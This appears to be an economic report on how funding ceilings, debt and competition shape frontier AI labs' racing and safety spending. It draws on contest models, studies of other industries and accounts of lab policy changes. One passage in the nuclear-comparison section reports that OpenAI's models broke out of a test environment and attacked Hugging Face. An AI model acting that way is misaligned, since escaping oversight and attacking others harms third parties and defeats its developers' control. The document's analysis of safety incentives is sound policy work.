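Che and Gale's result also requires a cap that nobody can exceed at any price. In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, Kaplan and Wettstein (2006) let rivals exceed the cap at a rising cost. Che and Gale's reply of the same year restates the finding that a cap has no effect if it changes the cost of a bid only gradually. Rivals care about what a bid costs them, so they keep competing until the expected cost is the same as it was without the cap.

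Most ceilings in late 2026 are of this softer kind, because companies can still raise money by paying more interest or accepting a lower valuation. If Kaplan and Wettstein's argument carries over, labs in this position would bear the same total cost as before but get fewer chips. The race would neither ease nor intensify in money terms, but training compute would grow more slowly.

Two other changes to the model weaken the prediction of a fiercer race. Pastine and Pastine, in *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, assume that the politician who awards the prize already favours one side. Under that assumption, tightening a binding cap always reduces expected spending. AI customers often favour one lab because they have built their work around its products. Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, found that a lower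 cap can raise spending in particular cases, but always lowers the average calculated before anyone knows how much each rival values the prize. An outsider who knows little about the labs should therefore expect a hard, shared ceiling to reduce their total spending, though spending could rise instead.

### Does dearer compute make labs more careful?

How much labs spend in total does not determine how safe they are, since they can divide the money in different ways. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each lab buys compute at a given price and splits it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the labs' performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. Compute produces the two goods as follows:

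performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 is four to one, or an 80% chance. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. Jensen and colleagues find that when the labs are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

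Suppose that a higher price makes a lab halve both its performance compute and its safety compute, and that α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 2, the weaker model is so much easier to make safe that the odds of avoiding disaster rise from 4 (an 80% chance) to 5.7 (85%). If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety research matters more, and the odds fall to 3.4 (77%).

A ceiling that makes borrowing expensive works much like a higher price, so this result applies to soft ceilings better than Che and Gale's does. But nobody has measured θ for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which is slight evidence that θ is low. That finding is about polite and inoffensive answers from small models, so it is little evidence of whether models that can run a company's computers will be easy to control.

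Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens when one lab gets cheaper compute than its rivals. A very large discount makes disaster unlikely, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. A small discount often makes disaster more likely. By this logic, a rich parent company makes the race safer only if its lab gets far ahead. However, Jensen and colleagues point out that the result fails if labs value performance for its own sake, and companies that sell their models clearly do. The model also doesn't allow labs to enter or leave the race, and its results come from numerical solutions for a range of chosen values, not a general proof.

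### Leaving the race or outlasting it

In a patent race, the first firm to finish gets everything, so a firm that has fallen behind may do best to stop. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and the laggard has a 10% chance of winning it. Staying in the race is then worth $10 billion, so the laggard should leave if staying costs $15 billion. The leader can then slow down because it has no rival left. Rising costs therefore ease the race by driving out laggards. A spending ceiling that stops the leader from speeding up can instead intensify the race by keeping the laggard in it. If the ceiling raises the laggard's chance to 20%, staying is worth $20 billion, which is more than the $15 billion cost.

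This logic fits AI labs only loosely. Patents don't stop rivals from building similar models, and a lab in second or third place can still sell its own. Positions also change quickly. Anthropic started about five years after OpenAI and had overtaken it in revenue by the third quarter of 2026. That example gives a trailing lab reason to stay in the race as long as somebody will fund it. When it does drop out, it may keep working on cheaper or more specialised models instead of closing.

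Labs with different ceilings can also compete by trying to outlast each other, if both lose money each year and the survivor will take the market. At its 2026 rate of spending, OpenAI would run out of cash in a little under three years, whereas Google DeepMind can rely on Alphabet's advertising business. If both labs knew which would run out first, that lab should give up at once and save its money. They keep going because neither knows how much investors will provide. If investors expect the richer lab to last longer and therefore stop funding the poorer one, they can end the contest early and make their own forecast come true.

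Che and Gale suggest that spending limits can make such a war of attrition more expensive too. Without limits, the weaker side gives up because it expects the stronger side to outlast it. Limits reduce the stronger side's advantage, so the weaker side keeps competing.

The rich parent companies, however, are not behaving as if they want the standalone labs to fail. Google and Amazon both help finance Anthropic and sell it computing power. If Anthropic collapsed, Google DeepMind would have one fewer competitor, but Alphabet would lose a large customer and an investment. A parent in this position may prefer that a rival lab survives and keeps buying computing power.

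### When would an indebted lab gamble?

A lab close to failure may take risks that it would otherwise refuse, because its lenders would bear most of the loss. Suppose a lab has $10 billion in cash and must repay $8 billion next year. If it does nothing, its shareholders keep $2 billion. It could instead spend all the cash on a training run with a 30% chance of producing a model worth $25 billion and a 70% chance of producing nothing of value.

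| | Keeps the cash | Gambles on the run (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders get | $2 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Lenders get | $8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |

The run destroys $2.5 billion of value on average, but it more than doubles the shareholders' expected payoff. Economists call this risk-shifting. Lenders normally guard against it by charging risky borrowers more, demanding collateral or forbidding certain uses of the money.

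Labs owe relatively little in ordinary loans, but their compute commitments work similarly, with cloud companies and chip suppliers in the role of lenders. Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chip leases could make the problem worse. Bondholders whom Broadcom protects have little reason to monitor the lab's spending, so Broadcom has to do it.

The temptation is strong only when shareholders have little left to lose. Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion, so its shareholders would lose far more than its suppliers if it failed. Amodei refused to order a trillion dollars of computing a year because he feared bankruptcy, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts a desperate firm would do. OpenAI looks more exposed because it has heavy losses and large compute commitments. But it has financed itself mainly by selling shares, so its investors would still bear much of the loss.

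No frontier lab has yet come close enough to insolvency to test the theory. If it is right, labs would become more cautious as money gets tighter while their shares are still worth a lot, and would start to gamble only once the shares were nearly worthless.

### What the big spenders did when cash ran short

If a shortage of cash eased the race, the companies whose free cash flow turned negative in 2026 should have cut their spending plans. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the 2026 capital expenditure plans of four large technology companies, shown here in billions of dollars. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate.

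| Plan as of | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | over 140 |
| July | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 |
| October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 |

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They were on course to spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2024, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter, 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, but none of them lowered its spending plan. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow and the only one to cut its plan, which it did because other companies were late in delivering data centres, not because it had chosen to invest less. Amazon has said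 it will spend considerably more in 2027.

This is good evidence that negative free cash flow alone does not make these companies slow down, but weaker evidence of a race. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% over the year to the third quarter, Microsoft's Azure by 48% and Google's cloud by 103%. A company growing that fast would build more data centres even if it had no rivals. Most of the money also goes to things other than frontier training, so a lab could slow its training spending without visibly changing its parent's total.

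Meta is a better test because its return on AI comes mainly from more effective advertising, not from selling computing power. Its free cash flow fell from about $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later, yet it raised the bottom of its spending range by $5 billion. Better advertising may justify some of this, but 王 notes that Meta's work on future models and "superintelligence" also needs continued investment. Meta is acting as one would expect of a company that fears falling behind and can still pay.

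Investors may yet force a change. Meta's shares fell after its results, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, and Alphabet's fell by more than 12% on 29 October, its largest one-day drop since going public. Some observers think the companies would welcome a pause. *Die Schwäche der AI-Aktien wird zur Stärke der Mag 7* (2026), a German market commentary, argues that doubts about AI take pressure off the technology giants to invest, which would leave them with more cash and stronger market positions. The richest companies would then outlast weaker rivals, saving money while those rivals lose their funding. The October spending plans show no sign of a pause yet.

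### Who has left the frontier?

A few would-be frontier labs have already dropped out of the race, long before the largest companies ran short of cash. In 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI. All three start-ups then turned away from training the largest general-purpose models. They trailed rivals with much larger budgets, and their leaders moved to richer companies, as a patent-race model would predict. The exits did not slow the race, because the companies that hired those leaders kept spending.

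xAI's merger with SpaceX followed a different course. The lab joined a company that could support it, and SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to xAI's competitors. Renting out chips brings in money and reduces what xAI itself can use, so it could be the start of a partial retreat or simply a good use of spare capacity. The group may grow further, since 王 reports that SpaceX and Tesla are considering a merger. Tesla has meanwhile lowered its own 2026 capital expenditure forecast from over $25 billion to over $20 billion, though that also covers cars, factories and robots.

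A leading lab might persuade a laggard to drop out of the race by sharing some of its technology. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader gains from such a deal. The deal works only if the two are not too close in capability. No such deal between frontier labs is publicly known, and competition authorities would have questions about one.

New competitors have also appeared. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, now the best American open-weight model, even though its free cash flow had fallen to minus $33.5 billion the quarter before.

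### How far behind are the followers?

A ceiling changes the race most if followers can catch up with a leader whose training budget has stopped growing. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect lets more developers train a model of a given quality, while the performance effect lets everyone, including the leader, train a better model for the same money. The leader therefore stays ahead even as others match its older models. When better models stop being more useful, however, the leader gains nothing from further progress and the others gradually close the gap.

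Leaders have also widened the gap by increasing their budgets faster than everyone else. In Pilz and colleagues' longer version (2023), they add that this can continue for only a limited time. A simple formula shows what happens next. If leader and follower have equally good methods and their budgets stay in the same proportion,

lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

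Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget, both budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, and better algorithms and chips make each dollar four times as effective every year. Each lab's effective compute then grows 14-fold a year, and the follower is about 10 months behind. If a ceiling stops both budgets from growing, the lag lengthens to about 20 months, because the follower's effective compute grows only fourfold a year. If the ceiling stops only the leader, the follower can catch up, and would match the leader's spending in a little over three years by doubling its budget every year.

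The actual lags are shorter than this. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. The lag at release shows no clear trend since 2024:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
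|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

Followers are somewhat further behind on other measures. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Followers may be training on material that resembles the public tests, so Raschka's three months is probably at the low end. Labs also keep unreleased models, which lengthens the true lag.

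Even so, followers are closer than some people expected. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) forecast that rising costs could leave only a handful of companies at the frontier, and that developers cut off from the newest chips would trail by two to three years. Chinese labs have faced US restrictions on advanced chips since 2022 and now trail by months. Scharre's estimate assumed that followers would train their models from scratch, but they can also learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' outputs.

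If followers stay close by copying, they would catch up soon after the leader stopped improving but would find it harder to overtake it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run outcome as a question of economics more than ability, because followers also need revenue to pay for their next models. Amazon's Ergo is three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, far more than Moonshot could. Equal budgets would therefore not necessarily produce equal models, which weakens the prediction that a shared ceiling leads to a close race.

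Close followers also make winning less valuable. If an open-weight model matches a new closed one within three to six months, the leader has only that long to charge for abilities nobody else offers. Suppose imitation halves the value of winning in Che and Gale's example, from 200 to 100 for the stronger lab and from 100 to 50 for the weaker one. Expected spending without a cap then falls from 75 to 37.5. A cap raises spending only if it is below half of what winning is worth to the weaker lab, and that half is now 25. The cap of 49, which had raised spending to 98, therefore leaves it at 37.5.

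## Is safety work cut when money is short?

Companies in several other industries have become somewhat less safe when they ran short of money, though one well-known case suggests the opposite. The AI labs' record is harder to interpret because most of their known cutbacks in safety work came while investors were offering them more money than ever. Haste or a change of view explains those cutbacks better than a shortage of money does.

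Models of AI races can't settle this question, because their results depend on how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, which nobody has measured. There is at least data on whether companies in other industries cut safety work when money is short.

### Injuries at indebted companies

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched workplace injury records from a US government survey with the financial accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. Their sample covers 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 companies from 2002 to 2009. The workplaces averaged about four injuries a year per hundred workers.

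They first compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between, say, a foundry and an office. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ), its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. That would take the average workplace from 4.1 injuries per hundred workers to about 4.4. Injuries serious enough to keep people off work rose by 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later debt, so accidents are unlikely to have caused the borrowing.

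The results for cash were less clear. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this difference disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They then looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A tax holiday in 2004 let US companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The financial crisis hit companies hardest if their debts happened to fall due just as lenders stopped lending. Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to non-oil factories and shops owned by oil producers.

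In all three cases injuries fell where the owner gained cash and rose where it lost cash, compared with similar workplaces elsewhere. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow would change injuries by 8–12%. The tax holiday and the crisis produced cash shocks less than a third that large, and the observed changes in injuries were about 2–4%.

Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 19 companies. In the crisis test, the companies with debt falling due differed from the others before the crisis, and their injury rates were already following a different trend. Still, the three events affected different companies at different times, so to explain the results, a single hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern in all three.

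Cohn and Wardlaw think companies cut safety spending because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to show investors. Safety officers told them that budgets were an important obstacle to safety. In an extreme case, investigators blamed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each additional injury costs a company about $99,000 in market value, though they warn against taking the figure too literally. If it is roughly right, companies short of cash cut safety spending that would have paid for itself.

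An earlier study by Filer and Golbe seemed to contradict this, because it found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. But it counted violations that inspectors recorded, and a company can save money on things that inspectors do not check. A lab that did the same would keep the evaluations it publishes and cut research that outsiders would not notice was gone.

### Airline profits and accidents

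Airlines are more like AI labs than factories are, because their accidents also endanger customers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) in the previous year. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

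The estimate is a little less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. But the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline with its own average. This counts against the idea that some airlines have good managers who make them both profitable and safe.

The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines in Rose's sample, while profit had no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Between 1981 and 1986, an extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reports of near-accidents and other hazards at the smaller airlines, but slightly more at the largest. Rose suggests this may be because big airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely. She also warns that airlines differ in how honestly they report hazards, so the number of reports is a poorer guide to safety than the number of accidents.

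If the same holds for AI, a bad year would hurt safety work more at a standalone lab than at Google DeepMind, because Alphabet can cover DeepMind's shortfall. Alphabet could still choose to spend less on safety.

A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their financial results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, the university where Madsen carried it out. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its goal, where a small saving could decide whether managers reached it. Labs that list on the stock market will face such goals every quarter. This evidence suggests that a badly failing lab might be more careful than one just short of its forecast, whereas the theory that indebted companies gamble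 predicts the opposite.

### Is it the money or the hurry?

A shortage of money and a hurry to sell can both lead a company to neglect safety, and they often occur together. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separated their effects by studying US metal mines in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*. When the world price of a metal rises, a mine has more money to spend on safety, but each hour it stops for repairs also costs more in lost sales. The study found that price rises substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules, so the hurry to sell had a larger effect than the extra money. When a mine's cash flow rose without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell.

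This suggests that the reason for a spending ceiling matters as much as the ceiling itself. If demand for AI collapsed, labs would have less money for safety work but also less to gain from rushing. If demand stayed strong and labs could not raise enough money to meet it, they would be short of money for safety work and still have reason to rush. Late 2026 looks more like the second case. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, and Alphabet still spent more than its operations brought in.

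Lenders can add to the pressure. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke a condition of their loans, which gives lenders a say in running the business. Workplace safety then got worse because the lenders pushed for lower costs. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could gain similar influence over a lab that fell behind on its compute commitments. They would have good reason to stop the lab from risking their money on a reckless training run, but they might also see alignment research as an expense that could wait.

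### Why competition did not make reactors more dangerous

US nuclear power is the main counterexample. From the late 1990s, electric utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers that had to compete on price. Critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales.

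Safety at the reactors that changed hands improved, if it changed at all. They had fewer unplanned power changes (a sign of a malfunction), fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Accidents did not increase even though the reactors were producing far more electricity. Davis and Wolfram had already found that they generated over 40 billion more kilowatt-hours a year after the sales.

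Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Lei and Tsai (2019) later challenged them in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller reduction in unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, the sales did not measurably make the reactors less safe, which is still evidence against the critics' fear.

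Hausman (2014) attributes the result to the cost of an outage. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so in a competitive market it earned large profits every day it operated. A safety problem that closed it for months cost the owner far more than the repair. Under the old price regulation, customers had covered most of the utility's costs, so it had less reason to avoid an outage. She stresses that the profit incentive improves safety only with a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Owners also have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, because the law limits their liability. An owner about to close a plant for good might also skip repairs, since there would be no future profits to protect.

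#### Would the same incentive work for AI?

A lab could lose revenue after an accident. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that can leave with little or no notice, and a lab known for dangerous models would struggle to keep them. But an accident would not automatically stop a lab's income, because no US regulator can order a lab to switch off a model as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to close.

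In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's revenue still rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter. It might have risen faster without the attack, but any penalty was far less severe than a six-month reactor shutdown is for a power company.

Labs also differ from the reactors in the timing of safety work, and in this respect they are more like the mines. Good maintenance keeps a reactor running, so it supports both safety and income. A lab does much of its safety testing before a model goes on sale, and each week of testing is a week without income from that model. Since rivals may match the model within months, those weeks are a noticeable part of the time it could be profitable.

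Hausman's exception for plants facing closure may also apply. A profitable lab has years of income to protect, but a lab that expected to run out of money before its next model paid off would have much less reason to spend on preventing later accidents.

### The pledge of 20% of OpenAI's computing

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it.

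*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six anonymous sources who knew the work of OpenAI's safety team. All said the team never received anything close to the promised amount. It got a much smaller share of OpenAI's quarterly computing allocation, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between allocations. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of computing held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

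The promise was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The difference is large because OpenAI's computing was growing so fast. Suppose the computing it had secured by July 2023 equalled one year's use at the time, and its use then tripled every year. Spreading a fifth of the original amount evenly over four years would take 5% of OpenAI's computing in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. The team was dissolved during the first year, when that share would have been largest.

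Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled for computing and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." A lack of money is a poor explanation for the shortage. Microsoft was financing OpenAI generously, but chips were scarce in 2023, and other researchers and customers could not use the chips that the team was using. Leike's account suggests that OpenAI was rushing to release products.

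Office politics also contributed. In November 2023, Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and he never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing got worse from then on, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for it. Another source said the problems had existed from the start.

OpenAI's view of how to do safety research was also changing. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman put more weight on testing the models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. If they meant it, some of the computing power the team was denied may have gone to other safety work. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether this happened.

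The case is still relevant to a future ceiling because OpenAI failed to keep a public promise when computing power was scarce, even though money was not. A lab short of both would find such a promise harder to keep, particularly one without a yearly amount that outsiders could check.

### Less time for testing in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for danger, after allowing months for earlier ones. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model. GPT-4 had about six months of testing before its release in March 2023, and one of its testers told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also said it had little time.

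OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. This has some merit, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a lab that releases a new model every few months changes less each time than OpenAI did with GPT-4. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. The discovery two months into testing GPT-4 suggests that people sometimes need weeks with a model to find the others.

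OpenAI most likely cut testing time because it was in a hurry. It had just announced a $40 billion funding round and could easily have paid its testers for another month, but delaying the release would have cost more than the extra testing. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so if a month's delay had lost it 5% of that month's sales, it would have lost about $55 million. The 5% is made up, but the example shows why a lab with plenty of money may still cut testing time. A bigger safety budget would therefore not necessarily have helped.

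### What the labs promise if rivals do not slow down

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* list the dangerous abilities each company tests for and the safeguards it needs before going further. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more capable faster than it could make them safe. Since 2024, both companies have loosened their promises in ways that depend on what competitors do.

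The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by certain sophisticated insiders.

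Under the framework it revised in April 2025, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up its promise to stop training even if its competitors did not. Version 3 of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still says it would delay development under some conditions, chiefly if it were ahead of its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time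 magazine that if Anthropic stopped training while competitors continued, it would help nobody.

A shortage of money cannot explain this change, since Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier the same month. Kaplan denied that commercial pressure was behind it. The stated reason is that Anthropic changed its view about whether one lab's restraint does any good. But that argument depends on a race, since it would have no force if rivals were slowing down too. It is therefore hard to tell haste from a change of view, and a lab under commercial pressure has an obvious motive to find the argument convincing.

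These clauses could matter more near a ceiling than they do now, because they tie each lab's safeguards to those of its least careful serious competitor. If one lab ran short of money and released a dangerous model without proper protection, OpenAI could lower its own requirements under its policy, even if it had plenty of cash. One lab's financial trouble could thus weaken safety at several others. OpenAI's policy sets conditions meant to limit this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

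OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. This is weak evidence about the company's behaviour, since a mission statement does not determine its safety budget.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly since it dissolved Superalignment. In October 2024 it broke up a team that advised on readiness for very capable AI, and in February 2026 it broke up another that worked on the company's mission. Its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes his departure as the latest of many. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, reports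 that an executive in charge of both research and safety was to replace him.

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent it. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team*, then added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

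The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. In both, senior staff are in charge of separate dangers, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. That could matter because a danger that involves several fields, such as a model that improves its own skill at breaking into computers, may need somebody to look at all of them together. OpenAI says Jain does this. To judge that claim, outsiders would need to know how many people report to her, how much computing power they have and whether she can stop a release.

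The original report comes closest to explaining the reorganisation as a way to save money, because it says OpenAI was streamlining before its stock market listing. But a reorganisation without job losses saves little. As recently as December 2025, OpenAI had advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares, which does not suggest that the department was short of money. The listing might still have influenced the reorganisation if managers wanted a simpler organisation or fewer people who could delay a product.

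A change of view fits the facts better. Altman and Brockman called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" in 2024, and OpenAI has moved safety staff closer to its other researchers since then. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously when OpenAI moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority. Researchers who sit with the people building a model can find problems early, but they may also find it harder to object when their manager is responsible for finishing the model on time.

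OpenAI's best-known safety researchers resigned, which is some evidence that a shortage of money was not the cause, since a company short of money dismisses staff. Kahn counted at least six who left in the months around Leike's resignation, besides Leike and Sutskever. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leaders. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar work, so his departure weakened OpenAI's safety research but did not reduce the total done at frontier labs.

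### Where safety work has grown

Other labs were expanding their safety teams while OpenAI was losing people. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their group working on the dangers of very capable AI had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Alphabet had ample free cash flow at the time, so this growth is consistent with the studies of other industries. It does not show what Alphabet would do now that its free cash flow is negative.

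Anthropic took on a substantial new cost in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against people seeking help to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That protection includes smaller models that screen conversations. An early research version of the screening raised the computing needed to serve customers by about 24%. By January 2026, Anthropic's researchers had reduced that increase to about 1%.

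The potential savings made that improvement worth making. At the early rate, screening would have added more than $500 million to the $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, compared with about $24 million at the later rate. A tight budget would give a lab even more reason to look for such savings, but also a reason to drop any safeguard that stayed expensive.

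Letting METR assess its research from the inside in 2026 probably cost Anthropic little money, but it risked unwelcome findings. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) describes a plan by the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to give away a billion dollars, partly to help with job losses caused by AI. Those grants are separate from the company's budget for testing and securing its models.

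### Why nobody can compare safety budgets

No frontier lab publishes a safety budget that outsiders can compare with another lab's or follow from year to year. Cohn and Wardlaw could not find systematic figures for workplace safety spending in other industries either, because most companies do not track it, but they could count injuries instead. AI has no equivalent record, since serious accidents are rare and the labs themselves detect and report many of them. A lab that looks harder for misbehaviour will find more of it, just as a careful airline may report more hazards than a careless one.

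Labs would also have to agree on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Securing its parameters against theft protects both the public and the company's most valuable property. If one lab counted all of this as safety work and another counted none of it, they would report very different safety budgets even if they were otherwise identical.

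Even an accurate figure for safety's share of compute spending could mislead. OpenAI's R&D compute budget grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If safety's share had fallen from 4% to 3% over that period, safety researchers would still have had $270 million instead of $200 million. That is an improvement if their main task is basic research, which does not become more expensive when the lab trains more models. If they have to test every model, the increase may not keep up with the work, because the number of models and their abilities are growing too.

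Spending may be a poor measure of a lab's safety work. The cost of longer testing before a release would be mainly lost sales, and giving a safety team the power to stop a release costs nothing until the team uses it.

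## How does financial pressure change what labs release and when?

A longer safety test costs a lab mostly in lost sales, which matter more if the lab has promised to pay for its computing in advance. Whether this pressure leads to an earlier release depends on how busy the lab's chips are. A lab with idle chips gains by selling its best model to everyone at once. A lab that can't serve all its customers may do better to keep the model for its own researchers or sell it to a few buyers at a high price. OpenAI and Anthropic each rushed some releases and held back others in 2025 and 2026, but it is hard to show that financial pressure determined the date of any particular release.

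### What a month of delay costs

Labs commit to data center capacity in advance because a builder who has borrowed to construct it needs a tenant who can't leave. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus at about $41 billion, or $8.2 billion a year over five years, before electricity, staff and interest. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a gigawatt costs roughly $10–15 billion a year. The price depends heavily on the length of the contract, according to figures drawn from builders' disclosures and a bank's estimate in the newsletter article *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

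| How long the buyer must pay | One gigawatt for a year | One gigawatt for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | $9.7–18.7 billion | $0.8–1.6 billion |
| Three years | over $20 billion | over $1.7 billion |
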